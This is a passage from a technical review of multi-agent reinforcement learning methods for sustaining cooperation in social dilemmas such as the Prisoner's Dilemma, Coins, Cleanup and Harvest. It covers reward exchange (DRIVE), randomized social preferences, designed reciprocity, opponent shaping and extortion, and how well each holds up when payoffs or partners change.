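MATE's protocol may explain its poor result. In the original game, an agent whose coin is stolen loses 2 points. A token of 1 doesn't make up for that, so the agent penalizes the thief. In the scaled-down game the agent loses only 0.2, so the same token can leave it ahead and lead it to reward the thief. Altmann and colleagues' own method, MEDIATE, adjusts the token to the agents' estimates of future reward and has them agree on a common value. MEDIATE reached 93% or 97%, depending on the version.

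### DRIVE and the exchange of reward differences

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, remove the fixed payment altogether. In their method, DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), agents exchange differences between their own rewards, which grow and shrink with the payoffs. At every step, the exchange works as follows:

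1. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its current reward to its neighbors.
2. Each neighbor subtracts this number from its own average reward in the current round of training and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. Each neighbor subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own.

Suppose one player repeatedly exploits another under payoffs of $T = 5$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$. The defector reports 5, and the cooperator, whose average is 0, replies with −5. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 5, which swaps $T$ and $S$. Against a cooperator, cooperating now yields 3 and defecting yields 0. Against a defector, cooperating yields 5 and defecting yields 1. The swap removes both greed and fear whenever $T > R > P > S$, so it still removes them if only $T$ rises.

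The full swap occurs only after sustained exploitation, because the reply depends on the neighbor's average. If two players have been cooperating and one defects for the first time, the other's average is still close to 3. The reply is then −2, which leaves the defector with 3 points, the same as it would have earned by cooperating. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that one unlucky step would not trigger a large penalty.

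The researchers tested DRIVE in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 rounds of training. They measured behavior instead of reward: how often both players cooperated, how often agents took their own coins, and how late in each episode they were still finding apples. With constant payoffs, DRIVE and MATE cooperated most in Coins and Harvest, and DRIVE did about as well as the best methods in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers then changed the rewards during training in four ways.

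| Change in rewards | Multiplier over the 4,000 rounds | DRIVE | MATE with a token of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady increase | from 1 to 5 | little affected | held up only in Harvest |
| Exponential decay | from 1 to about 0.02 | little affected | cooperated less in every game |
| Increase in steps | from 10 to 13 | little affected | cooperated less in every game |
| Shrinking waves, plus a small constant | between 1 and 0, reaching 0 several times | brief dips, then recovery | cooperated less in every game, without recovering |

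DRIVE's dips came when the multiplier was close to zero and all outcomes gave almost the same reward, so there was briefly no dilemma to solve. LIO deteriorated in every game except four-player Coins, where it had started out less cooperative than DRIVE and MATE. In some cases MATE did worse than ordinary learners.

The token inequality helps explain why MATE survived the steady increase only in Harvest. Altmann and colleagues estimated the four payoffs per step for two-player versions of Coins and Harvest. The last two columns follow from their estimates.

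| Game | T | R | P | S | Smallest sufficient token | Smallest sufficient guilt, β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Coins, 2 agents | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Harvest, 2 agents | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.2 | 0.66 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a token of 1 is too small as soon as payoffs grow at all. In Coins, it is too small once payoffs have more than doubled, but in Harvest it is large enough until payoffs reach five times their original size, where the steady increase ended. The stepwise increase began at ten times the original payoffs, which is beyond the limit in all three games. The Harvest experiment had twelve agents, so the two-player estimate is only a rough guide there.

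### Did inequity aversion fail because the payoffs changed?

Altmann and colleagues list inequity aversion among the methods that are sensitive to changes in reward, and report that it failed in their Prisoner's Dilemma both before and after they rescaled the payoffs. Their own payoff matrix points to a different cause. Guilt reduces the payoff from exploiting a cooperator to $T - \beta(T-S)$, so an agent cooperates with a cooperator if

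$$\beta > \frac{T-R}{T-S}.$$

Scaling or shifting the payoffs doesn't affect this threshold, which is 1/3 in their game. They used $\beta = 0.05$, a value that Hughes and colleagues chose for games played over many steps, where the penalties add up. In the matrix game, it lowers the exploiter's payoff only from 0 to −0.15, which is still far better than the −1 from mutual cooperation. The formula should therefore fail at every scale, as it did.

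Raising $\beta$ alone might not have been enough, because the researchers also set the envy coefficient to 5, which lowers the exploited player's payoff from −3 to −18. At $\beta = 0.5$ the game would be a Stag Hunt, but an agent would have to be about 97% sure that its partner would cooperate before cooperating itself, compared with 67% without envy.

Altmann and colleagues also prove that scaling and shifting rewards leaves learning with DRIVE unchanged if training standardizes each agent's returns, as theirs did. The proof works because the differences that agents exchange scale with the rewards. The penalties in the inequity-aversion formula also scale with the rewards, so the same argument applies to that method. The researchers nevertheless report that the reward changes affected inequity-averse agents in Coins, which the formula doesn't explain. Those agents never did better than ordinary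 learners there.

### Limits of the DRIVE results

The agents in these experiments kept learning while the rewards changed. The results therefore show that a rule for exchanging rewards can keep working without retuning, but not that a frozen policy would work under new payoffs. Within each round of training, the researchers applied the same multiplier and constant to every reward, which preserves the order of the payoffs except when the multiplier is zero. They did not test a change in one payoff alone, such as a higher $T$.

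A change in the order of the payoffs could make DRIVE harmful. Suppose they became $T = 5$, $P = 3$, $R = 1$ and $S = 0$, so that both players did better if both defected. Swapping $T$ and $S$ would still make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player did, and each would earn 1 point instead of 3. An agent that weighs both players' rewards equally would switch to defecting, because its reward depends on how well both players do rather than on a particular pattern of exploitation.

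Some of the sustainability in Harvest may have come from agents removing other harvesters, as in the experiments of Perolat and colleagues. In the twelve-player game, DRIVE agents usually tagged each other more than MATE agents did. By the two-player estimates above, a pair earns 0.6 points per step when both hold back, but 0.89 when one disables the other and harvests alone. These payoffs violate the condition $2R > T + S$, which Leibo and colleagues include in their definition of a social dilemma.

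Finally, DRIVE relies on honest reports. A defector that never reports its reward keeps the full payoff of 5, and its victim keeps 0. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent gains no stable advantage because it gives up the benefits of the exchange, but their payoff table shows no loss for it in the two-player game. A false reply can also penalize a cooperator or protect a defector. In larger groups, one honest neighbor is enough to penalize a defector that reports its reward, but no exchange based on self-reports can penalize one that doesn't. If an unfamiliar partner doesn't use the protocol, the original dilemma remains.

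### Moving trained policies between payoffs

*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) trains pairs of agents in copies of a Stag Hunt with randomly altered payoffs, then evaluates the resulting policies in the original game. Some of the altered games make hunting together easy to learn, even if selfish learners in the original would almost always settle on foraging. If the four payoffs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance that at least one of $N$ pairs has learned to hunt together is at least $1 - 0.6^N$, or more than 99% for ten pairs.

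This is an easy kind of policy transfer. A policy in the matrix game is only a probability of hunting, and hunting together is stable in the original game once a pair has learned it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a pair that had learned to cooperate under gentler payoffs would also keep cooperating while its weights were frozen, but a new partner could exploit either player. To avoid that, a policy would have to respond to its partner's actions.

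## Reciprocity learned from randomized social preferences

The main weakness of prosocial rewards is that a selfish partner can exploit an agent that cooperates unconditionally. A reciprocal agent cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, so a partner can't gain for long by exploiting it. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained agents that learned to reciprocate without any reward for doing so. The same procedure worked in several games, but Baker trained new agents in each one, so the results show transfer of the training method rather than of a trained agent's behavior. An agent moved to an unfamiliar game would have to recognize what counts as defection there, which is likely to be harder than coping with new payoffs.

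### Sharing rewards at random

Baker's method, randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP), changes the agents' rewards at the start of every training episode. It splits the agents into random groups, some of which may contain a single agent, and gives the members of each group random shares in one another's rewards. Agent $i$ then learns from

$$\tilde r_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, r_j, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1,$$

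where $r_j$ is the reward that the game pays agent $j$ and $W_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ puts on it. The weight is zero if the two are in different groups. With two players, the method pairs them in half of the episodes and leaves both selfish in the other half.

Each agent sees only its own noisy reading of every weight in $W$, along with the noise level of that reading. Baker draws the noise levels at random between zero and a maximum, separately for each agent and each weight, so one agent may know almost exactly how much it shares with its partner while the partner has little idea.

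After training, Baker removes the sharing and the noise and tests the agents in the original game, where each agent keeps its own reward and knows that it does. The agents have already met this situation, or something close to it, in training, so the test shows whether cooperation lasts when agents have no social preferences, but not whether it carries over to a new environment.

### Why not knowing friend from foe rewards reacting

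Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs of $T = 4$, $R = 2$, $P = 0$ and $S = -2$. Suppose an agent puts weight $w$ on its partner's reward and $1-w$ on its own. In a single round, it does better by cooperating if $w$ is above 1/3 and by defecting if $w$ is below, whatever its partner does. When the method pairs two agents, $w$ is above 1/3 three quarters of the time. An agent with a poor estimate of $w$ doesn't know which action will give it the higher weighted reward.

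An agent that is unsure whether it shares rewards with its partner can learn from the partner's behavior. A partner with a clear reading of whether they share rewards will probably cooperate if they do and defect if they don't, so the uncertain agent does well to copy it. This gives even a selfish partner a reason to cooperate, because defecting leads the agent to defect in later rounds. That incentive remains in the original game, where the agents don't share rewards and have no uncertainty about it.

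Baker notes that an agent trained with a mix of tit-for-tat players and constant defectors would learn to cooperate with the former and defect against the latter. Selfish agents that train together rarely learn this, because they usually all end up defecting and so never meet a partner that returns cooperation. Randomized preferences give them more varied partners. Baker also cites a 1982 result by the economist David Kreps and colleagues about Prisoner's Dilemmas of known length. Rational players would normally always defect in these games, but they often cooperate if they are unsure whether the other player prefers to cooperate.

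### Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma

During training, each episode had a 10% chance of ending after every round, so it lasted ten rounds on average. The agents observed both players' last moves and the round number, and their networks had memory. In tests of exactly ten rounds, agents trained with selfish preferences ended up always defecting. Agents trained with random preferences learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, and learned this sooner when the maximum noise level was higher.

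To test whether this cooperation was conditional, Baker paired the trained agents with a partner that always defected and one that always cooperated. The agents defected more often against the partner that always defected. A player interested only in its own payoff would do best to defect against both, so the difference reflects learned reciprocity rather than a best response to these partners.

Reciprocity never emerged when paired agents shared rewards equally and had no noise in their readings. Under those conditions, an agent knows whether it is playing with a teammate, whose reward counts as much as its own, or with a rival, so it has nothing it needs to learn from the other agent's moves. Baker's criterion for reciprocity was lenient, requiring only that a policy defect at least once more against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator.

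Noise by itself was not enough either. Baker compared three versions with the same maximum noise level:

- When both agents received identical readings, they learned to defect and never reciprocated.
- When their readings differed but had the same noise level, they cooperated with each other but often kept cooperating with the constant defector too.
- When both the readings and the noise levels differed, as in the standard method, they reciprocated strongly.

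This comparison supports the idea that agents learn to react because their partners may know something they don't. Reciprocity was also much more stable when each agent had a 10% chance of using an earlier version's weights, which exposed learners to a wider range of behavior.

### Reputation among three players

Baker also trained groups of three. In each round, two randomly chosen agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma while the third could see their moves. Episodes lasted 20 rounds on average, and each agent had a random identity code that let the others recognize it.

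In the Hold Out test, Baker kept the trained agent out of the game until the last round, then matched it with a constant defector or a constant cooperator that it had only watched. Agents trained with noisy random preferences usually treated this partner as it had treated others. Selfish agents and agents trained with random preferences but no noise never learned to do this.

The Prior Rapport test was harder. The trained agent first played a few rounds with a cooperative partner, which then played a constant defector. Finally, the agent played both. Ideally, it would cooperate with its old partner and defect against the constant defector. In some training runs it cooperated with the partner up to 60% more, but Baker describes the behavior as far from perfect. This behavior required noise and a lot of practice with earlier versions.

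One difficulty is that the old partner may have defected against the constant defector in self-defense. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analyze this problem mathematically for reinforcement learners. A reputation based only on a player's own moves does not show whether a defector was exploiting a good player or punishing a bad one. They show that learners can sustain cooperation under rules that also take the recipient's reputation into account. Baker's agents had no built-in rule, so they had to learn one. Baker later found that reputations emerged much more reliably when some weights were negative, so that an agent could gain from another's loss.

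### Cleanup, Harvest and coalitions

Baker drew the preferences the same way in every game. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents trained with random preferences reached group rewards comparable to those of earlier methods, while selfish agents did not. Random preferences were enough even when agents could see them exactly, without noise.

Noise made reciprocity more stable in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and agents in the reputation tests never reciprocated without noise. For Cleanup and Harvest, Baker reports the group's total reward but no tests with agents that always defect. The agents in these two games may have learned to clean and to leave apples unpicked whatever the others did, in which case a free rider could exploit them.

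In Oasis, a physics-based survival game, cooperation between two agents came at the expense of a third. Three agents compete for food that can support only two. Agents trained with random preferences died less often than selfish ones, but the deaths were distributed very unequally among them. At the highest noise setting, a single agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, because the other two formed a coalition and kept it away from the food.

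Baker did not move any policy between games. The agents in each game started from scratch, and those in Cleanup and Harvest had a different network from the others. Frozen policies were tested only in the game they had trained in, and only their preferences, their partners and the length or order of play changed.

### Reciprocity by design

Other researchers have built reciprocity into the agent instead of waiting for it to emerge. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, adapted tit-for-tat to two-player games played over many steps. An agent can't simply copy its partner's last move in such games, since the two may be in different situations. Their agent, called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), works as follows:

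1. Before meeting a partner, it learns two pairs of policies in self-play, a cooperative pair that maximizes the sum of both players' rewards and a selfish pair.
2. During the game, it starts with the cooperative policy and compares each of its partner's actions with the one that the partner's cooperative policy would have chosen.
3. If the two actions differ, it simulates the game forward from each of them and records how much the partner stands to gain.
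4. When the recorded gains pass a threshold, it plays the selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained, then returns to cooperating.

In Coins, two amTFT agents earned 63 points each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two selfish agents. Against a selfish partner, an amTFT agent scored 16 points less than a selfish agent would have, while an unconditional cooperator scored 58 points less. An amTFT agent's partner earned 33 points more by cooperating than by defecting. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish learner alongside a fixed amTFT agent, the learner came to cooperate.

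Judging actions by their value was essential. A simpler agent switched permanently to the selfish policy as soon as its partner did anything the cooperative policy wouldn't have done. It earned only 2 points with a copy of itself, because it treated harmless differences as defection.

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, avoided simulation and allowed for degrees of cooperation. They trained one selfish agent, the "innovator", alongside one or more "imitators". Each imitator received the game's reward minus an intrinsic penalty that grew with the difference between its niceness and the innovator's. In one version, the researchers wrote a measure of niceness for each game. In the other, the imitator learned to estimate how much the innovator's actions raised or lowered the imitator's future reward.

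Groups with imitators outperformed selfish groups in Coins and in five-player versions of Cleanup and Harvest, although they cooperated less fully in Coins than agents using amTFT did. The innovator's cooperation depended on the imitators. When Eccles and colleagues put copies of a trained Cleanup innovator together and let them keep learning, they soon cleaned less and the group's reward fell. An innovator moved to a new setting without imitators would lose the incentives that had made it cooperate.

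Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, removed the need to know the partner's rewards. Their agent learns a value function $Q_i(s, a_i, a_j)$, which estimates its own future reward in situation $s$ from both players' actions. It also learns to predict the partner's response, $\hat a_j$, to each action it might take. To estimate how its actions affect the partner, it swaps the two roles in its own value function:

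$$Q_i^{C} = Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) + \alpha\, Q_i(s, \hat a_j, a_i).$$

Maximizing this sum gives a cooperative policy, and maximizing it with the last term subtracted instead of added gives one that harms the partner. The agent switches to the harmful policy for a fixed number of steps when the value it has received from its partner's actions falls too far below what it would expect from a cooperative partner.

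Morri and colleagues tested the method in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Without the switch, the cooperative agent earned 0.7 points per round against a selfish PPO learner, which earned 3.7. With the switch, the pair earned a combined 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two PPO learners. The method worked whether the reciprocating agent was frozen or still learning. In the frozen case, the agent's policy transferred to a new partner, but in the same game.

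### How patient the players must be

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, reciprocity can hold only if future cooperation is worth more than an immediate gain. Suppose two players cooperate until one of them defects, after which both defect forever. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, cooperating pays when

$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} > T + \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma > \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

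The threshold is 0.5 in Baker's game. Each round had a 90% chance of leading to another, so the effective discount was 0.9, well above the threshold. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's closely related condition for games played over many steps, the value of mutual cooperation must exceed that of mutual defection by more than $d/\gamma$, where $d$ is the most a player can gain from a single uncooperative action. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, $d$ is $T-R$, and the condition reduces to the one above.

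A discount of 0.9 stays above the threshold in Baker's game under most changes in payoffs. Like the weight that a prosocial agent needs, the threshold stays the same when all four payoffs are scaled or shifted together. Raising $T$ from 4 to almost 6 increases it only to about 2/3. At 6 or more, taking turns exploiting each other would yield at least as much as mutual cooperation, so the game would no longer meet Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma. Raising $P$ matters more because it makes punishment milder. At $P = 1.8$, the threshold is 0.91, so a discount of 0.9 is no longer enough.

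Baker's agents observed moves but not payoffs, so a pair that had stopped learning would behave the same way whatever the payoffs were. The threshold matters when a partner can still learn, because it indicates whether that partner would gain by cheating.

Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure that agents learn it. Baker's selfish agents had the same discount factor of 0.9 and still defected. The threshold for recorded gains in amTFT is set in points, like the fixed payments that Altmann and colleagues tested, so a designer would probably have to reset it if the payoffs were rescaled.

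Forgiving strategies can require more patience. Geng and colleagues studied win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after both players have made the same move and defects otherwise. After a defection, it punishes for one round and then returns to cooperation. The discount must exceed $(T-R)/(R-P)$ for this strategy to be stable. That threshold equals 1 in Baker's game, so no discount below 1 would be enough there. In Geng and colleagues' simulations, where the threshold was 0.25, learners reliably arrived at this strategy. The simulations also showed that the unforgiving strategy could become unstable when agents were very patient and explored little. A change in payoffs can therefore rule out a robust form of reciprocity even if the basic condition still holds.

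New dynamics can change the amount of patience required without changing the immediate temptation. Geng and colleagues analyze a game with a productive state and a degraded one. Cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives the other player $b_A$ in the productive state or $b_B$ in the degraded one. Any defection leads to the degraded state in the next round, and mutual cooperation leads to the productive one. Cooperating in both states is stable if

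$$\gamma > \frac{c}{b_A-b_B}.$$

With $c = 1$, $b_A = 5$ and $b_B = 2$, the threshold is 1/3. If $b_B$ were 4.5, no amount of patience would be enough, because degradation would harm the players too little. The agents in this game respond to the state of the world, not to each other's past moves. Something similar may help explain why noise was unimportant in Cleanup and Harvest, where a dirty river or a stripped orchard hurts everyone. It can't be the whole explanation, since selfish agents failed under the same conditions.

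### Recognizing defection in a new game

In games played over many steps, the same behavior can be harmless in one game and selfish in another. An agent that stays among the apples free rides in Cleanup if others do all the cleaning, but does no harm in Harvest if it leaves enough apples for more to grow. A policy that learned to retaliate in one of these games could punish the wrong behavior in the other.

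The designed methods deal with this in different ways, and all of them need something new from the designer or from further training.

| Method | What it treats as defection | What it needs in a new game |
|---|---|---|
| amTFT (Lerer and Peysakhovich) | Actions by which the partner gains compared with cooperating | New policies, knowledge of the partner's rewards and usually a simulator |
| Imitation with a written measure (Eccles and colleagues) | Low scores on a measure chosen by the researchers | A new measure and new training |
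| Imitation with a learned measure (Eccles and colleagues) | Actions that lower the imitator's expected reward | New training and players in equivalent roles |
| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (Morri and colleagues) | Actions worth less to the agent than a cooperative partner's | New training and two players with similar roles |

Defection takes a different form in each game, so Eccles and colleagues wrote a separate measure for each. They counted coins of the wrong color taken in Coins, waste removed in Cleanup, and, in Harvest, the other apples growing near each apple an agent took. Training also produced a measure that captured some of these differences. In Coins, it rated taking the imitator's coins at −0.35 on average and other actions close to zero. But the researchers had to swap the colors in the innovator's observations so that one measure could apply to both players.

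Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, built an agent with a simpler rule: it cooperates while its own total reward stays above a threshold and defects otherwise. The threshold comes from simulated games with cooperators and defectors. The rule works even when the agent can't see its partner, as in their game Fishery, where two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake. A young fish is worth 1 point, but becomes worth 3 if an agent lets it swim across.

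They also tested the rule in a version of Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2. They then changed the loss to 20 points with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing, which kept the average loss the same. They reused the cooperative and selfish policies from the ordinary version without retraining them. This is policy transfer, though only to a game with riskier payoffs. The table compares their agent with amTFT.

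| Version of Pong | Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Extra loss to a defector, compared with defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | amTFT | −1.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Ordinary | Watches its own rewards | 0 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Risky | amTFT | −3.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Risky | Watches its own rewards | −0.2 | 12.2 | −5.7 |

In the risky version, a defector could exploit the agent that watched its own rewards, because the losses often came too late to reveal the defection within a game of 1,000 steps. The amTFT agent still gave its partner a reason to cooperate, because it judged actions by their expected consequences. Both agents used the same underlying policies, so the failure came from the rule for detecting defection.

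*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) also relies on expected consequences. Its agents, called Reciprocators, keep a running balance of how much a partner's actions have raised or lowered their expected reward. They receive an intrinsic reward for helping a partner whose balance is positive and for harming one whose balance is negative. They can respond to a harmful action before its effects arrive, but they need accurate estimates of future reward, and a change of game could make those estimates wrong.

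Even with a good estimate of harm, an agent may not be able to identify defection when there are several ways to cooperate. In Cleanup, one agent can clean while another harvests, or the two can take turns. An agent trained on one arrangement may mistake the other for free riding. Eccles and colleagues give this as a reason amTFT would struggle in such games, since it compares a partner with a single cooperative policy.

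Morri and colleagues encountered a related problem in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of the game where agents can also zap each other. Total reward averaged 14 for two PPO learners, 16 when one partner was the switching agent and 18 when it was the agent that always cooperated. With only five runs and wide error ranges, this order is uncertain. The difference in behavior was clearer, as the switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 11,000 for cooperative agents playing each other. Zapping a partner stops it from cleaning, so punishment that works in a Prisoner's Dilemma can damage the public good that both players need.

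## Agents that learn to adapt to new partners and new games during play

Researchers can train agents to work out how to behave while they play, instead of giving them a separate way to recognize defection in each game. Some of these agents have adapted to unfamiliar partners with their weights frozen, and some have learned to cooperate. There is much less evidence that they would cooperate in an unfamiliar game, because the most detailed study of how such cooperation arises used only the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

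### Learning to learn

Meta-learning means training an agent on many tasks so that it gets better at adjusting to a new one. A task can be a partner, a game or both. Training changes the network's weights slowly, over many episodes. Within an episode, the agent adapts faster by using the network's memory of earlier events. This faster adaptation is called in-context learning.

If an agent's partner in training may be either a tit-for-tat player or a constant defector, training favors policies that find out early which one it is. Researchers can then freeze the weights and the agent will still adjust to its partner. However, it has practiced adjusting only to what varied in training, so if the partners varied but the game didn't, it never had to work out which game it was playing.

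### Games in which a whole policy is the move

An agent can also influence what its partner learns, which is known as opponent shaping. An early method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), predicts the partner's next learning step and takes it into account. LOLA assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which treats other agents as a fixed part of the environment. This assumption is false when two LOLA agents play each other.

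Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, avoided this assumption by treating learning itself as a game. In their meta-game, one turn is an entire episode of the ordinary game:

1. The state of the meta-game consists of the policies that all players used in the last episode.
2. The agent's move is to choose its whole policy for the next episode.
3. Its reward for the move is its total reward in that episode.
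4. The other players then update their policies, which produces the next state.

An agent that maximizes its reward over 100 such turns may accept a loss now to make its partner more cooperative later. The method, M-FOS, needs no model of how the partner learns.

Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, kept the meta-game but restricted agents to small changes of policy. Let $x$ stand for all the players' current policies and $f_i(x)$ for player $i$'s expected reward under them. A naive learner changes its policy in the direction that increases $f_i$ fastest. Their method, MeVa, uses the meta-value $V_i$ instead, which also counts the rewards that later policies will bring:

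$$V_i(x) = f_i(x) + \gamma V_i(x'), \qquad x_i' = x_i + \alpha \nabla_{x_i} V_i(x).$$

Here $x'$ is the next set of policies, $\gamma$ discounts later turns and $\alpha$ sets the size of each change. The agent has to see its opponent's policy parameters, and the method doesn't yet scale to neural network policies.

The table shows average rewards in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 when both cooperate and −2 when both defect. In Chicken, each player gets −100 in a head-on collision. The LOLA and M-FOS figures come from Lu and colleagues.

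| Method | Prisoner's Dilemma with a naive learner (own reward / learner's) | Prisoner's Dilemma with itself | Chicken with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1.30 / −1.52 | −1.09 | −85.96 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 / −2.14 | −1.01 | −0.01 |
| MeVa | −0.55 / −2.00 | −1.05 | −0.08 |

M-FOS and MeVa cooperated with copies of themselves but exploited naive learners. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between exploiting and defecting. The learner received less reward than it would have from mutual defection.

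LOLA cooperated with itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did terribly in Chicken, because each agent drove straight ahead to force the other to swerve. The size of the failure is uncertain, since Cooijmans and colleagues measured −1.64 for the same pairing, but a method that produces cooperation in one dilemma can still produce collisions in another. Researchers trained all three methods separately in each game, so these experiments test whether a training method works across games.

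### A frozen shaper with new partners

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), Khan, Willi and colleagues tested whether a trained policy transfers to new partners. Their agent, Shaper, is a single network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next, so it can follow how a partner changes. They trained Shaper with naive learners, froze it, and paired it with 100 new naive learners that started from scratch.

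In a spatial version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Shaper earned 22.4 points per episode and its partner 21.5, compared with 5.6 each for two naive learners. In Coins, the same training method produced an agent that exploited its partner, earning 4.6 points while the partner lost 3.4. Two naive learners both stayed near zero.

Shaper's technique in the spatial game also depended on the details of that game, in which players collect tokens that stand for cooperation or defection. Early on, Shaper took almost all the tokens, especially the defection ones, which left its partner little to collect except cooperation tokens. This technique would not work in Cleanup, where a player defects by not cleaning.

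Frozen Shapers also scored lower with some unfamiliar agents. In the spatial game, two Shapers playing each other earned about 16 points each, as did two M-FOS agents. When Khan and colleagues paired a Shaper with an M-FOS agent, the agents earned 7.3 and 5.1 points, hardly better than naive learners.

In another test, the partner stopped learning after two episodes of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which had not happened in Shaper's training. Shaper responded by switching to defection, whether the partner was a defector or a full cooperator. This is successful adaptation, but it means that such an agent could exploit a partner with a frozen cooperative policy.

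### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Agents that shape naive learners often discover extortion, a type of strategy that the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner makes cooperation the partner's best option but keeps the larger share of the gains.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with $T = 2$, $R = 1$, $P = 0$ and $S = -1$, an extortioner might cooperate 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. If the partner always cooperates, it earns an average of 0.6 per round, while the extortioner earns 1.2. The partner would earn an average of 0 in the long run if it always defected, so it does better by cooperating.

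When two such extortioners play each other, each lapse leads to another until cooperation dies out and both end up earning nothing. But each gives the other a reason to cooperate more. If both raise their 80% to 100%, they are playing tit-for-tat and can earn 1 point per round.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found this pattern in trained agents. They used naive learners, which see only the current episode and update their weights often, and learning-aware agents, which see many episodes in a row and update less often. Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive ones, even if they started out always defecting. When two extortioners then trained together, they became cooperative.

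Cooperation also emerged in groups that mixed naive learners with learning-aware agents, but agents in groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. The researchers explain that these agents never see anybody learn, so they can't discover that their own behavior changes what others do later. In mixed groups, learning-aware agents have an incentive to stop defecting because of the naive learners and to stop extorting because of the other learning-aware agents.

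Their training rule has to account for how a naive partner learns. The partner plays $B$ games at once and updates its policy from all of them, so an action in one game can affect its later behavior in every game. The rule therefore reinforces an action in game $b$ in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(G_b^{\text{now}} + \sum_{b'=1}^{B} G_{b'}^{\text{later}}\right),$$

where $G_b^{\text{now}}$ is the agent's remaining reward in the current episode of game $b$ and $G_{b'}^{\text{later}}$ is its reward in all later episodes of game $b'$. This detail mattered. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with M-FOS's rule, which gives too much weight to the current episode, the whole group defected.

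They then trained new agents in CleanUp-lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup. Learning-aware agents trained in mixed groups earned more together than agents trained with earlier methods, divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less. When paired with naive agents, they left more of the cleaning to their partners. Based on five training runs, the training method transferred from a matrix game to a simple spatial one.

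### In-context co-player inference

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether naive learners and the learners that extort them need to be two kinds of agent. An agent that adapts to its partner within an episode resembles a faster naive learner, so others should be able to extort it. If it also updates its weights between episodes, it can learn to extort others, so one kind of agent could fill both roles.

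They used a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from the extortion example above. Each learning agent played half its episodes with another learning agent and half with a fixed strategy chosen at random. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents had to infer who their partner was from the moves alone.

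The researchers trained small recurrent networks with two algorithms. The first, A2C (advantage actor-critic), is a standard method closely related to A3C. The second, predictive policy improvement (PPI), is a new method that trains a network to predict the agent's own actions, observations and rewards. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice toward the action that does better in the simulations. PPI then retrains the network on the resulting games.

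Agents trained with either algorithm learned to cooperate with each other across ten random seeds. Two changes to the training removed the cooperation.

| Partners in training | Does the agent know who its partner is? | Result between learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Half learning agents, half random fixed strategies | no | cooperation |
| Half learning agents, half random fixed strategies | yes | mutual defection |
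| Another learning agent only | no | mutual defection |

In the second condition, agents saw either the five probabilities of a partner's fixed strategy or a signal that the partner was a learning agent, so they no longer had to infer anything from its moves. Weis and colleagues argue that agents then have no incentive to develop in-context learning, and that without it a partner cannot extort them. Reciprocity in Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments also depended on uncertainty about partners.

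To check this explanation, the researchers separated the process into stages:

1. They trained an agent only with random fixed strategies. It learned to identify each one and switch to the best response within the episode.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 points per round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C. The second figure is higher than the 1 point from mutual cooperation.
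3. They took two extortioners and trained them together. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative within an episode, and the weight updates then reinforced the change.

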